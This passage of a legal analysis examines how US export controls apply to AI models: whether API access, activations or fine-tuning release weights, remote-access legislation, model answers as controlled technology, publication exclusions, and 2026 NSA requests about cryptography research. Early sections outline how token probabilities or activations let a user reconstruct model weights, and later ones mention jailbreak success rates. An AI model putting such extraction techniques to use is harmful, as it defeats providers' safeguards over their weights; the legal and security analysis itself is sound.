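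Some APIs return text along with the probabilities the model assigned to each possible next token, which can reveal part of the model itself. In a typical language model, the last step multiplies a list of *d* internal numbers by a matrix of weights with one row for each of the *V* tokens in the vocabulary, which gives *V* scores. *V* might be 200,000 and *d* only 10,000. The lists of scores therefore all lie in a space of about *d* dimensions, however many prompts a user sends. By collecting slightly more than *d* complete lists, the user can work out *d* and recover the final matrix, up to an unknown change of coordinates.

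This discloses a small part of the model. The user gets one of its hundreds of matrices, in scrambled form, and one fact about its architecture. An API that returns only the few most likely tokens reveals less, unless it also lets users raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens, which allows them to reconstruct the full list of scores. A court would probably see this as closer to reverse engineering than to a release, although a company that knew a customer was doing it would have a weaker argument.

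In fine-tuning through an API, the customer uploads examples, the provider trains the model further on its own server, and the customer then sends prompts to the modified version. This may let the customer do much more with the model, and perhaps weaken its safeguards. But the provider still returns mostly text, and the customer learns no more about the weights than before. The test for release depends on what the user learns, so fine-tuning is probably no more of a release than an ordinary prompt, even if it is more dangerous.

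A release most plausibly begins when a provider lets users read the model's activations in bulk. Activations are the intermediate numbers that a model computes while it processes a prompt, and researchers study them to find out how the model works. Suppose one step multiplies a list *x* of 10,000 activations by a matrix of weights *W* to give a new list *y*. A researcher who can read both lists for 10,000 different tokens can arrange them as the columns of two square matrices, *X* and *Y*, and calculate

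*W* = *YX*⁻¹

as long as none of the *x* lists is a combination of the others. One long document could supply enough tokens. By repeating this for the other matrices, the researcher could in principle reconstruct most of the model.

A company could repeat the argument from object code and say that the researcher still has to do the algebra, but this would be less convincing than it is for text answers. The activations are information about the model's internal workings even before any calculation, and the company has chosen to send them. Sending them looks a lot like the "written exchange" of technology in section 734.15. It would be different if the researcher saw only a summary, such as a graph of how strongly the model represents a certain concept.

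In a locked environment, an outside researcher runs experiments on the actual weights but cannot copy them off the company's machine. This may be less of a release than an API that returns activations, because the researcher has only potential access to the weights until something reveals them. An environment that returns only test scores reveals little, but the lock does not help much if the researcher can print the weights or export activations freely. If the company ships the locked machine to London with the weights on it, it exports the weights regardless of what the researcher sees. Encryption that meets BIS's standard might cover the journey, but probably not the decrypted weights once the machine is running them abroad.

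Access is easiest to classify when someone holds a copy of the weights. The Harvard Law Review essay describes access to the weights themselves as "probably a technology release", and a company that gives someone the file has transferred it whether or not access alone counts as a release. Even this rarely needs a licence at present. The differences between these kinds of access would matter if BIS listed weights again, or sent a company a letter requiring a licence to release them.

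### The Remote Access Security Act

The House passed the *Remote Access Security Act* on 12 January 2026, by 369 votes to 22. The bill would amend ECRA to add remote access as a separate category alongside export, reexport and in-country transfer, so BIS would not have to show a release.

The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's access to an item over a network from a different location. The item must be under US export jurisdiction, and the Commerce Secretary must determine that its use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The access can be purposeful, knowing, reckless or negligent, though the bill does not lower the state of mind that prosecutors must prove for a crime.

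The users in Berlin and Chicago would both meet the main part of this definition, because each is a foreign person using a network to reach a server somewhere else. It makes no difference that the Chicago user is in the United States. Because the definition covers any "item", BIS would not need to decide whether weights are technology, source code or object code. A provider could argue that someone who sends a prompt gets access to a service and not to the weights, but that person would still be remotely using the chips in the server, which are also items.

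The bill would not restrict anyone until BIS wrote regulations specifying the items, users and licence requirements. BIS would have to tell the relevant committees what risk each regulation addresses, how it does so and what it might cost the economy, but it would not need their approval. The Senate version is more specific about AI. According to Latham & Watkins, it includes remote access for training models that could help with weapons of mass destruction, or that could carry out offensive cyber operations or surveillance that undermines human rights. This applies to people who rent chips to train models, not to people who ask an existing model questions.

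The bill is evidence that BIS lacks this power today, since Congress would have little reason to grant it twice. David McCormick, one of the Senate sponsors, said that when foreign actors train models on chips they access remotely, BIS "has no authority to require a license". But John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, said the bill "makes it clear that cloud compute is subject to U.S. export control law". Commerce could quote Moolenaar to argue that the bill only confirms a power it already has. Courts usually give little weight to what later lawmakers say about an older statute, particularly when their bill has not passed, so neither remark would decide a case. BIS's own opinions are better evidence. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) notes that cloud companies have built their compliance on the nearly twenty-year-old understanding that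 supplying computing power is not an export.

The House passed an earlier version in September 2024, but the Senate did not act on it. The current bill may be stalling too. In August 2026, PolicySoup's tracking page, *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood*, still showed it with the Senate Banking Committee. In June 2026, Moolenaar and Josh Gottheimer introduced a milder proposal, the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to Commerce. Gottheimer did not want adversaries "simply renting what they can't buy", the news agency IANS reported in *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

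### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

BIS then used its existing powers to restrict some of this renting, adding section 744.24 to the EAR in the rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) said the aim was to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around restrictions on advanced chips.

The section requires a licence to export, reexport or transfer the chips (and related equipment, software and technology) if the seller knows they will go into a data centre that provides a lot of computing power to certain customers. Those customers are companies that are based in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or whose ultimate parent is based there. The Bureau of Industry and Security calls this "a logical extension of existing controls", because sellers already needed a licence to ship the chips to those companies. The section does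 not require a licence for remote access itself.

The threshold is 12,000,000 in total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster. This measure multiplies the trillions of operations a chip can perform per second by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100, an AI chip from 2022, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of about 15,800, so roughly 760 of these chips would reach the threshold. A company cannot avoid the threshold by spreading a customer's work over several small sites, because BIS adds together data centres that are networked to share work as a unit.

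Suppose a data centre in Norway orders 2,000 H100s and has agreed to reserve half of them for a company in Shanghai. If the US seller knows this, it needs a licence, and BIS decides case by case. If the data centre instead signs the contract with the Shanghai company a year after delivery, it needs the licence itself, because the chips' use has changed. Data centres that were already providing this much computing power when the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or they "face future export restrictions". BIS made an exception for commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops use to suggest products.

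The rule could still affect some users of hosted models. It covers both direct and indirect access to computing power, and BIS intended it to address running advanced models as well as training them. If a Chinese company sent so many prompts that answering them took more than 760 H100s in an overseas data centre, BIS might decide that the data centre was providing significant computing power to that company. That decision would depend on the amount of hardware involved, and neither the prompts nor the model would become exports.

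The rule also leaves a gap within the United States, because it applies only when someone exports, reexports or transfers the chips. In 2016 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defined a transfer as a change of use or user within a foreign country. A data centre in Virginia that buys its chips from a US supplier and rents remote access to a company in Shanghai does none of these things. BIS would need a law like the Remote Access Security Act to require a licence for that.

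## When a model's answer is itself controlled technology

Using a hosted model is probably not an export of the model, but its answer may be an export if it contains controlled technology, such as an unpublished process for making a listed component. BIS did not rule out this theory in its 2014 opinion on cloud software.

The theory that a model's answer can itself be controlled technology has firmer support in the regulations than the idea that giving someone access to a model releases the model. It also covers much less, because most answers contain nothing that needs a licence.

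### What makes an answer controlled

Whether information counts as technology under the EAR depends on what it is necessary for, so a model's answer can qualify just as an engineer's could. Read literally, the definition includes advice on descaling a kettle, but that advice needs no licence for most destinations because kettles are EAR99. A sonnet is not technology, and BIS's *Part 734* generally places such information outside the regulations.

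Many entries on the control list cover only "required" technology, which is a narrow category. BIS's *Part 772* gives the example of a product that is controlled only if it runs at 400 MHz or more. Three production technologies let a manufacturer reach 399 MHz, and adding two more lets it reach 400. Only the additional two are "required". An answer explaining the first three might help the manufacturer a good deal, but an entry of this kind would not control it.

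ITAR's counterpart, technical data, also depends on content, but eCFR's *§ 120.33 Technical data* excludes general system descriptions, public-domain information, and scientific and engineering principles commonly taught in schools and universities. An explanation of how gyroscopes work is therefore not technical data, but unpublished instructions for making a missile's gyroscope probably are.

Steptoe's *Artificial Intelligence and the Landscape of US National Security Law* (2024) lists technology for certain optical sensors and chemical plants as examples of answers the EAR might control. A model can also write source code. If the code is for a listed item, showing it to a foreign user in Chicago could be a deemed export, although returning only a compiled program would not be.

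### Two requests about one component

Suppose the 400 MHz product is a component whose ECCN requires a licence for export to China but not to Canada, and no licence exception applies. Two engineers in Shanghai send questions to a model hosted in Virginia. The first asks why such components are hard to run at high frequencies, and the model gives an explanation found in undergraduate textbooks. The second describes a production line whose components reach only 399 MHz. The model works out the two techniques the line is missing, which nobody has published, and lists the settings for each.

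The first answer needs no licence, because the material is already published and would not help anyone move from 399 MHz to 400 MHz. The second contains controlled technology, and sending it to Shanghai is an export to China that requires a licence.

The second answer would need no licence if the engineer were a Canadian in Toronto and the component's only restrictions were those on the list, but it would still need one if the engineer were a Chinese citizen on a work visa in Chicago. If a published patent described both techniques, the answer would be outside the EAR regardless of its destination.

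The techniques also have to work, because a wrong recipe is not information necessary for producing anything. The government would therefore need evidence that the answer was substantially correct.

### Rules written for known recipients

Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel, former State Department lawyers at the Law Reform Institute, develop this theory in *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, published in Just Security. They think existing law can clearly cover a model's answers, because a missile schematic is as dangerous in a chat window as in a leaked document.

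The institute tested models from four leading US developers with an expert who had assessed for the State Department whether items fell under ITAR. Every model produced information that would probably count as technical data in at least one category of weapons or military equipment. The testers asked straightforward questions without jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). They did not build anything to check the answers, so the tests are better evidence that models will attempt such answers than that the answers work.

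Khawam and Schnabel mainly object that the rules assume discrete transfers of fixed information between known parties. A company that emails a blueprint can have an expert classify it first and can identify the recipient. A hosted model writes a new answer to each prompt, often for someone whose identity the provider cannot confirm. Classifying that answer could take an expert hours, and the result would depend on the user's nationality and location and on whether the information was already public.

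They describe the provider's position as a trilemma. It cannot reliably classify answers in real time, it cannot block every subject the export rules touch without severely limiting the model, and it risks liability if it releases the model with no controls. They add that blocking all those subjects would do little for security if Chinese laboratories offered comparable models without the same restrictions.

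Frazier (2026), in *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*, cites Khawam and Schnabel's analysis as a reason to doubt that the export rules were meant to cover AI models. Khawam and Schnabel do call the rules ill-suited to AI, but they also conclude that the rules already apply to models' answers, so their article better supports rewriting the rules than ignoring them.

The rules fit a laboratory's own staff much better. An employer knows its employees' nationalities and can control which internal models they use. Those models may be more capable than the public versions and have fewer safeguards, so a foreign employee might well receive an answer that contains controlled technology. Khawam and Schnabel recommend technology control plans, which universities and defence companies already use. For a laboratory, a plan would include logging conversations with internal models, screening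 staff, training them and auditing compliance.

### Who exports the answer

The EAR define an exporter as the person in the United States with authority to "determine and control" the sending of items abroad. A user in Shanghai is not in the United States, so Khawam and Schnabel conclude that the most defensible choice of exporter is the company that built and deployed the model, which decides who gets access and which safeguards to use.

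This is probably right, though a provider could object that it only runs a computer for customers who decide what to ask. It could cite BIS's 2009 opinion on rented computing capacity, but that opinion fits an AI provider poorly because the provider's own model generates the answer.

For the user in Chicago, nothing leaves the country, so the question is who released the technology. Section 734.15 requires authorisation for any act that causes a release "to yourself or another person". A foreign user who tricks a model into revealing controlled technology might therefore be causing the release, much as BIS reasoned about hackers in 2016. The comparison is imperfect, because a hacker breaks into a database, while a user who tricks a model is usually a customer receiving an answer from the provider's own system.

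Responsibility is less clear when one company builds an app on another company's model. The app company chooses the customers, but the model company generates the answers and may never learn who reads them. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025) say in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* that the "developer or deployer" could be responsible, but they don't specify which. If an American user of the app emails the answer to Shanghai, that user is the exporter.

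The theory is also weaker if the server is abroad. An answer generated in Frankfurt for a user in Berlin never leaves Germany, so the EAR would apply only if the answer counted as US-origin or contained enough controlled US technology. Steptoe found no clear BIS guidance on when an answer counts as US-origin. Measuring an answer's US content would mean working out which training data produced it and what those data were worth, which may be impossible.

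### What the provider has to know

Khawam and Schnabel point out that civil liability for export violations is strict, so a provider can be liable for an unlicensed export it neither intended nor noticed. A jailbreak would not automatically excuse the provider. To establish criminal liability, however, prosecutors must prove that the violation was wilful.

Some other parts of the EAR do depend on what a person knows, including the controls on US persons who assist weapons programmes. Bloomfield and colleagues explain that these controls now cover any service that a US person knows "may assist or benefit" the design or production of biological weapons. A provider could violate them even if its answer came entirely from a textbook.

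Under the EAR's definition, BIS can infer knowledge if someone consciously disregards known facts or wilfully avoids learning them. An internal test showing that a model can explain how to make a toxin does not prove that the provider knows a particular customer is making one. If staff flag an account that keeps asking for help producing one and the company does nothing, the case that it knew is much stronger. Refusing to look at warnings would not protect the company.

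### Answers assembled from public sources

Much of what models learn comes from public web pages, and an answer that only repeats one should be outside the EAR as published information. The dispute is over answers that combine facts from many sources into something no single source contains.

In 2024, Steptoe considered it an open question whether a model's answer could itself be controlled technology, partly because it was unclear whether models could produce anything truly new. They now can, so only the legal question remains. Steptoe thought that controlling a new compilation of public data would go well beyond BIS's existing guidance, especially if a person could have compiled the same material. Khawam and Schnabel are more willing to treat an answer as new controlled information when a model turns scattered public facts into structured guidance.

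Each position is plausible for some answers. A list of ten published facts is hard to describe as unpublished just because a model compiled it. But suppose a process has six settings and the literature gives ten plausible values for each. Every value is public, but there are a million combinations. If nobody has published which one works, a model that identifies it has supplied new information. The more a model selects, corrects or calculates to produce an answer, the weaker the argument that the answer was already public.

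A provider might also argue that an answer is published because anyone can subscribe and ask for it. Khawam and Schnabel reject this because the model writes each answer for one recipient. The EAR's wording supports them, since it excludes technology that "has been made available to the public", and an answer can't have been made available before the model writes it.

### Answers that do not exist yet

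That point also limits the government's case, because a model that may be able to explain how to build a listed component reveals nothing to a user who never asks. An American engineer with the same knowledge can talk with foreign colleagues every day without making a deemed export, as long as the engineer doesn't disclose the controlled details. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology does not reveal it, and that reasoning applies at least as well to an answer nobody has generated.

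The government could reply that, with enough users, some controlled answers are almost certain. Suppose foreign users have 100 million conversations with a model each week, and one in ten million produces an answer that needed a licence. The provider should expect about ten unlicensed exports a week, even if it cannot predict which conversations will produce them. That expectation might be evidence that the provider knew its safeguards were inadequate, and it could be liable for all ten exports, but the other conversations would still not be exports.

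BIS treats making certain encryption software available for transfer abroad as an export unless the provider takes adequate precautions against unauthorised transfers. The general definition of export contains no similar provision, which suggests that making other technology available does not by itself count as an export.

### What safeguards do for the provider

A refusal prevents an export if it reveals nothing controlled. Many providers also use classifiers, separate programs that check prompts or answers and block dangerous ones. In the example above, a classifier that caught 99 percent of the controlled answers would reduce the expected number from ten a week to one every ten weeks. If it also wrongly blocked one in a thousand harmless conversations, it would interrupt about 100,000 a week.

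Civil liability is strict, so even a very good classifier is not a complete defence when it misses an answer. It does reduce violations, and having one makes it harder to claim that the provider disregarded a known risk. Khawam and Schnabel cite research in which professional testers got past models' safety defences more than 70 percent of the time, so a provider that never tests its filters would have little basis for relying on them.

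Location checks help with exports abroad because they suggest which country an answer is going to. But users can disguise their location, and a Chicago address doesn't show whether someone is a US citizen or permanent resident. Checking identity documents would help with both problems, and checking employers could identify people who work for restricted organisations. These checks are easier to run on a few hundred laboratories than on millions of consumers, so a provider could block the most sensitive subjects for the public and open them only to customers it has screened, after getting any licences it needs.

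Khawam and Schnabel want the government to set expectations along these lines, with stricter standards for the most dangerous technologies and more flexibility for ordinary dual-use information. They also want it to consider whether foreign models could already give comparable answers. When Khawam and Schnabel wrote, neither BIS nor the State Department had issued authoritative guidance on models' answers. BIS described its November 2026 rule on remote access as a measure about chips and servers when it announced the rule.

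### From restricting answers to banning users

The theory could support a licence requirement for defined categories of answer. Some detailed answers about cyberattacks may already need a licence under the entry for intrusion software technology. BIS could require licences for further categories by writing to a provider, if the answers contained technology and one of BIS's legal powers covered the intended users. The provider could then block those answers or apply for licences. Even a narrow restriction might face a First Amendment challenge.

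A ban on all foreign use is much harder to justify this way. It would stop the accountant in Lyon from getting help with a spreadsheet, and a Canadian engineer from receiving technology that needs no licence for Canada. The June 2026 letter also does not seem to have relied on this theory, since *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes the letter's licence requirement as covering the models themselves.

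In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) thinks that the definition of technology arguably covers dangerous cyber answers, but that Commerce would have to defend a ban on all foreign access as a precaution. Commerce would need to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not block those answers, a claim the company disputed. Even then, the harmless answers would not be controlled technology. The encryption provision is also precautionary, but BIS wrote it into a public regulation, and a company that takes adequate precautions can keep its software online.

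## What publication and fundamental research take outside the rules

Two exclusions take most openly shared AI research out of the EAR. Section 734.7 excludes published technology and software, and section 734.8 excludes the results of fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish. If either applies, nobody has to determine whether model weights are technology or source code, or check a colleague's nationality.

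### Why an exclusion is better than EAR99 status

Most transactions in EAR99 items need no licence, but BIS can impose a licence requirement at short notice by sending an is-informed letter. It cannot do this for items that are not subject to the EAR, which the 2001 regulations of BXA (as BIS was then called) described as "not affected by these regulations".

BIS could write to a US company that keeps its model weights secret and require a licence before it sends them to China. The same letter would have no effect on a company that had posted the weights of an equally capable model online, because the export rules don't cover published weights.

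The exclusions don't remove the controls on US persons, which depend on what someone does, so an American who uses a published model to help a foreign missile programme can still break the rules. Sanctions are a separate set of rules and can also still apply.

BIS can also narrow the exclusions by regulation, and it has done so twice for published material. According to eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* (2026), published encryption software stays under the EAR unless it meets certain conditions. Files posted online that a computer-controlled machine tool can use directly to make a gun or its frame or receiver also stay under the EAR. BIS added the gun exception in 2020 and extended it to more types of firearm in 2024. Ready-to-run weights are somewhat similar to those files, and BIS could write a similar exception for dangerous models. But it would have to amend the regulation, which it cannot do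 by private letter, and the amendment would probably face a First Amendment challenge.

### What counts as published

Under section 734.7, unclassified technology or software is published when someone has made it "available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination". The regulation's examples, which are not exhaustive, include subscriptions open to any individual, public libraries, open conferences and publicly available websites.

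This requires that the public be able to get the material and that the people who get it be free to pass it on. The second condition cannot rule out ordinary copyright, because scientific journals are a standard example of publication and their subscribers may not reprint them. It makes more sense as a rule against confidentiality, since journal readers can tell anyone what they have read, unlike someone who reads a blueprint under a non-disclosure agreement.

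Sending out a draft can also count as publication. The regulation covers manuscripts, datasets, algorithms and any other "representation of knowledge" that the author intends to make public if a journal or conference accepts it. The author can send this material to foreign co-authors, editors and reviewers, to conference organisers, and to researchers conducting fundamental research. A computer scientist in Boston can therefore email an unpublished training method to a co-author in Beijing as part of a paper they plan to submit.

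### Fundamental research and the 1985 directive

Even before publication, Section 734.8 excludes technology or software that arises during or results from fundamental research, as long as the researchers intend to publish it. A laboratory's foreign students can therefore take part in the work as it happens. BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* confirm that research intended for publication qualifies even if no journal accepts it.

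The idea of leaving fundamental research unrestricted comes from a Cold War dispute over whether Soviet scientists were learning too much from American universities. *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted*, a 1985 Physics Today editorial, traces the debate to a 1976 Defense Department advisory report. President Reagan more or less settled it with National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (White House, 1985). The directive defined fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly, and distinguished it from proprietary research and industrial development.

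The Reagan administration's policy was to leave the products of fundamental research unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible" (Reagan Library, 1985). If national security required control, the government was to classify the information. UIDP's *Contract Accord 7*, a guide to research contracts between universities and companies, quotes the rest of the rule, which barred agencies from otherwise restricting unclassified fundamental research except as US statutes provided. The Defense Department issued guidance in 2010 to ensure it followed this policy.

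The Physics Today editorial called the directive a milestone. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, published around the same time in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argued that it left a loophole for controls. The directive's exception for statutes is wide, because export control law is itself based on a statute. A presidential directive also binds only the executive branch, and a later president can withdraw it. Researchers who want protection from the EAR therefore have to rely on section 734.8.

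The regulation is broader than the directive. NSDD-189 concerns federally funded research at colleges, universities and laboratories. Section 734.8 does not mention who pays for the research or where it takes place, and it covers mathematics as well as science and engineering. The University of Hawaii, in a summary that combines the EAR with the arms rules, describes the exclusion as covering research at accredited US institutions of higher learning. The EAR's own text has no such limit, and one of its notes discusses research results that a "company" decides to keep secret, so a company's AI laboratory can also do fundamental research.

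### Restrictions that end the exclusion

Researchers can lose the exclusion by agreeing to certain terms. Under section 734.8, research is fundamental only if the researchers "have not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons", and it counts as intended for publication only to the extent that they are free to publish it. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (LBNL) tells its staff that the exclusion does not apply if they have accepted a sponsor's right to approve publication or citizenship limits on the research team.

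Some kinds of review do not bring research back under the rules. The table shows the effect of several common terms under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024).

| What the researchers accept | Effect on the exclusion |
|---|---|
| The sponsor checks the paper only for confidential information it supplied | None |
| A check only to protect patent rights, with a temporary delay at most | None |
| The sponsor can refuse permission to publish | Lost until the restriction expires or the sponsor removes it |
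| A government funder bars non-citizens from the project | Lost until the researchers have satisfied every such control and are free to publish |
| A general reminder that export control laws apply | None |
| Voluntary review by the US government | Applies once the researchers release the work in line with the review |

A researcher who breaks a publication agreement may still be outside the EAR. Official questions and answers in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) include the example of a scientist whose Energy Department grant requires clearance before publication. The EAR do not apply to the scientist's paper, but publishing it in breach of the grant's terms can bring penalties under other laws.

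### Controlled material that goes into the research

Section 734.8 covers a project's results but does not exempt controlled material supplied to it. Suppose a chip company gives a university the unpublished design of a controlled chip so that researchers can train a model to design better ones, and the researchers intend to publish the model. Their results can be outside the EAR, but showing the company's design to a foreign student is still a deemed export, for which the university may need a licence.

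Inputs and results are harder to separate in AI research because models sometimes memorise parts of their training data. The finished model might therefore reproduce the chip design when prompted, and the university could not take the design outside the export rules by calling the model a research result. The regulation allows a sponsor to review results for its own confidential information. Such a review would be a sensible precaution here, though checking a model for memorised material is much harder than checking a paper.

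If a company lends a university the secret weights of its best model to study how it works, the findings can qualify as fundamental research, but the weights stay subject to the EAR. That makes little difference while weights are EAR99, but it would matter if BIS put them back on the control list or sent the university a letter requiring a license.

### Open weights and downloads behind a form

Posting a file on a public website is one of the regulation's own examples of publication, so an ordinary open-weight release is outside the EAR. This is true whether weights are technology, source code or object code, because section 734.7 covers technology and software alike. (The AI Diffusion Rule's entry for model weights had its own exemption for published ones.)

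Until a company publishes its weights, they are normally subject to the EAR. If it emails them to a customer in Singapore a week before launch, it is exporting an unpublished item. Even if weights were on the control list, the better reading is that uploading them for publication would not need an export licence, because the upload itself makes them public and nothing in section 734.7 requires permission to publish.

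Open-weight licences often come with conditions. A ban on using the model for surveillance still leaves people free to pass the weights on. A ban on redistribution makes it less certain that the publication exclusion applies. The company could argue that copyrighted journals have the same restriction, but a reader can tell others what an article says without copying it, which isn't possible with a trillion weights. A company can be surer of the exclusion if its licence lets people share the file.

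An application form may limit who can get the weights. If the website approves everyone who enters a name and accepts the licence, the weights are probably still available to the public. If staff read each application and approve only recognised researchers, the weights are not publicly available. Cases in between are less clear. The University of Washington's *Publicly Available (EAR)* describes public websites as ones with "no access controls", and even an automatic form might count as an access control. The regulation does not contain those words, but its subscription example requires subscriptions to be open "without restriction to any individual". A form that rejects applicants from China would be hard to fit under that example.

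Leaked weights are a harder case. In early 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online for anyone to download. Section 734.7 does not specify who has to make the material public, so one could argue that the leak counts as publication. If the weights needed a licence, BIS would have a strong reason to resist this reading, because it would let someone end the controls by stealing the weights and posting them online.

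### Staged releases

In a staged release, a developer gives a model to a few people before the public, or releases smaller versions first. OpenAI published the smallest version of GPT-2 in February 2019 and held back the largest until November, partly to see how people misused the smaller ones. Under the EAR, each version would be published when OpenAI uploaded that version's weights, so the February release would not have taken the largest version outside the rules.

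Weights that a developer sends to early testers are unpublished. The developer could try to use the provision for drafts if the testers are researchers conducting fundamental research. Its case would be strongest if it sent them the weights with a paper it had submitted to a conference, and intended to publish both. Its case would be much weaker if it was waiting for the test results before deciding whether to publish the weights.

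### Universities and company laboratories

If a university trains a model, plans to publish both the paper and the weights, and has accepted no restrictions, its foreign students can work with the weights from the first day of training.

However, the plan has to cover the weights. If the university publishes the paper but decides to license the weights to a start-up, only the paper is outside the EAR. Under a note to section 734.8, results become subject to the EAR once someone decides to keep them "restricted or proprietary". The exclusion therefore applies to each result separately rather than to the project as a whole.

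Most leading AI companies publish papers on training methods, safety and interpretability, and keep the weights of their best models secret. The papers are outside the EAR, but publishing them does not take the weights outside it, even if the weights came out of the same research.

It is less clear when a company's unpublished findings qualify as fundamental research. Its staff usually need permission to publish, and a researcher who doesn't yet have it is not obviously "free to publish". The company could argue that it is the researcher and is only restricting itself. That argument is stronger for a laboratory that publishes nearly all its work in a given field than for one that decides case by case after checking whether publication would help its competitors. Once the company has cleared a paper for publication, its researchers can discuss the paper's contents with foreign colleagues.

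### The argument that a hosted model is already published

Section 734.7 gives subscriptions open to any individual as an example of publication, and anyone with a payment card can subscribe to a popular hosted model. A provider could therefore argue that its model is published and that BIS cannot restrict it by letter. The price used to be an obstacle to this argument, because an older version of the rule, *Published information and software* in the Code of Federal Regulations, required general distribution to be free or to cost no more than reproduction and distribution. The current text allows people to "purchase" the information and sets no maximum price.

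The argument fails because subscribers to a hosted model receive only its answers, whereas subscribers to a journal receive the articles themselves. The provider has made a service available to the public, but it has not published the weights or the code that runs them. Claiming publication would also weaken the provider's other legal positions. It presumably protects its weights as trade secrets, and it may have accused foreign laboratories of extracting its model's abilities, an accusation that would be harder to justify if it had published the model.

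A narrower version of the argument works. Whatever the provider has put in public documentation is published, and what any user can observe about the model's behaviour is at least close to being published. An employee who tells a foreign colleague that the model is good at finding a certain kind of software bug is probably not releasing anything secret. The provider has little need for the broader argument if using a hosted model is not an export.

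### Findings held back until someone can fix them

Safety and security researchers often delay publishing a flaw so that someone can fix it first, a practice known as responsible disclosure. Suppose a US laboratory finds a prompt that gets past the safeguards of several companies' models, tells the companies, and plans to publish in 90 days. Is the finding still fundamental research during those 90 days?

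Section 734.8 allows a temporary delay to protect patents, but it does not mention delays for repairs. The researchers' best argument is that they have accepted no restriction. They are free to publish tomorrow and have chosen a later date, so the work is still intended for publication. This is probably right if they really plan to publish on that date. It becomes harder to defend if they keep postponing publication, or if they signed an agreement that lets one of the companies veto it.

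Researchers may also publish a description of the problem and permanently withhold the prompt, in which case only the description is outside the EAR. A single prompt would still rarely need a licence, because most such findings would be EAR99, and the control list's entry on intrusion software technology has an exception for disclosing vulnerabilities. The exclusion for published material would matter more for a finding that the government wanted to keep secret, a situation cryptographers have had the most experience of.

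### The 1977 letter and voluntary review

In July 1977, Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which published much of the new academic research on cryptography. He warned that publishing this research, or presenting it at an upcoming symposium that foreigners would attend, could break the arms export rules. Meyer did not mention in the letter that he worked for the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency that makes and breaks codes. The agency denied being behind the letter, and a Senate committee later found that Meyer had acted alone.

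The letter frightened people anyway. The IEEE left responsibility with the authors. Stanford's lawyer was more confident of defending Martin Hellman, a professor, than of defending two of his students, so Hellman presented the students' papers at the symposium while they stood beside him. Nobody was prosecuted. In 1978, a Justice Department memo advised that applying the arms rules to such research would probably be unconstitutional.

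The NSA then tried persuasion. After its director, Bobby Inman, publicly warned of the risks of open research on cryptography, the American Council on Education set up a study group of academics and an NSA representative. In 1981 the group recommended that authors voluntarily send their papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes, and authors could refuse. George Davida, a computer scientist in the group, dissented. In 1978 the government had imposed a secrecy order on a cipher device Davida had tried to patent, but had withdrawn the order after protests.

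Some researchers took part in the voluntary system, and the NSA asked for few changes. A note in the EAR now covers this kind of voluntary government review. Under the note, a paper counts as intended for publication when its authors release it in line with the review and any resulting controls. The note does not require review, so an author who never submits a paper has nothing to comply with.

### The 2026 requests to AI companies

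Almost half a century later, the NSA was again worried about cryptography research outside its control, this time at AI companies. In early December 2026, the New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had paused such research at the agency's request. *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story in the Jerusalem Post, added Google. Reuters' unnamed sources said Google's work had stopped in November, and one said Anthropic's had been paused since October.

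Accounts of what happened differ. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that the Trump administration had asked the companies to pause, but that it was unclear whether all of them did. Democracy Now!'s *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat to Speech* (2026) describes the request as a directive that would also cut off academics' access to AI tools for encryption research. Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, reported that on 8 December the NSA disputed reports that it had asked for a pause.

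The joint statement that Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI released on 5 December confirms that researchers at both companies, while testing unreleased models, separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported these to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. They also said they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks. The statement does not mention a pause.

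The NSA is considering going further, according to Reuters' sources, with rules that would require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry and give the agency a first look at significant findings. Wheatley (2026) notes in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* that a clearance requirement would probably shut foreign employees out of research they had started themselves. For those employees, the effect would be much like a deemed-export ban, although Commerce would not have issued one.

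The case for secrecy is stronger now than it was in 1977. Hellman and the students were mostly proposing new ways to protect information, whereas the AI companies have found weaknesses in systems that people already use. Publishing the methods before those systems change could help attackers. VandeHei also reports that intelligence officials fear China could steal the companies' work.

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) was published the day before the joint statement. Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer who also co-founded a company that sells encryption products, supports caution about disclosing discoveries but opposes slowing discovery itself. Goldwasser argues that systems earn trust by surviving attacks and that other countries can find the same mathematics. The joint statement cites Goldwasser approvingly, which is a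 little inconsistent if the companies had in fact stopped the research.

The benefit of stopping the research depends on how far behind other countries are. Wheatley reports that some experts put the best Chinese models about 90 days behind American ones. If that is right, stopping the research gains little time, while the companies do not expect to finish moving their systems to safer encryption until the first half of 2027. Castro (2026) adds in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* that the NSA has secretly weakened encryption before, by influencing a US standard for generating keys. That makes it a poor choice as the only organisation to see new weaknesses first.

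### What legal force a request has

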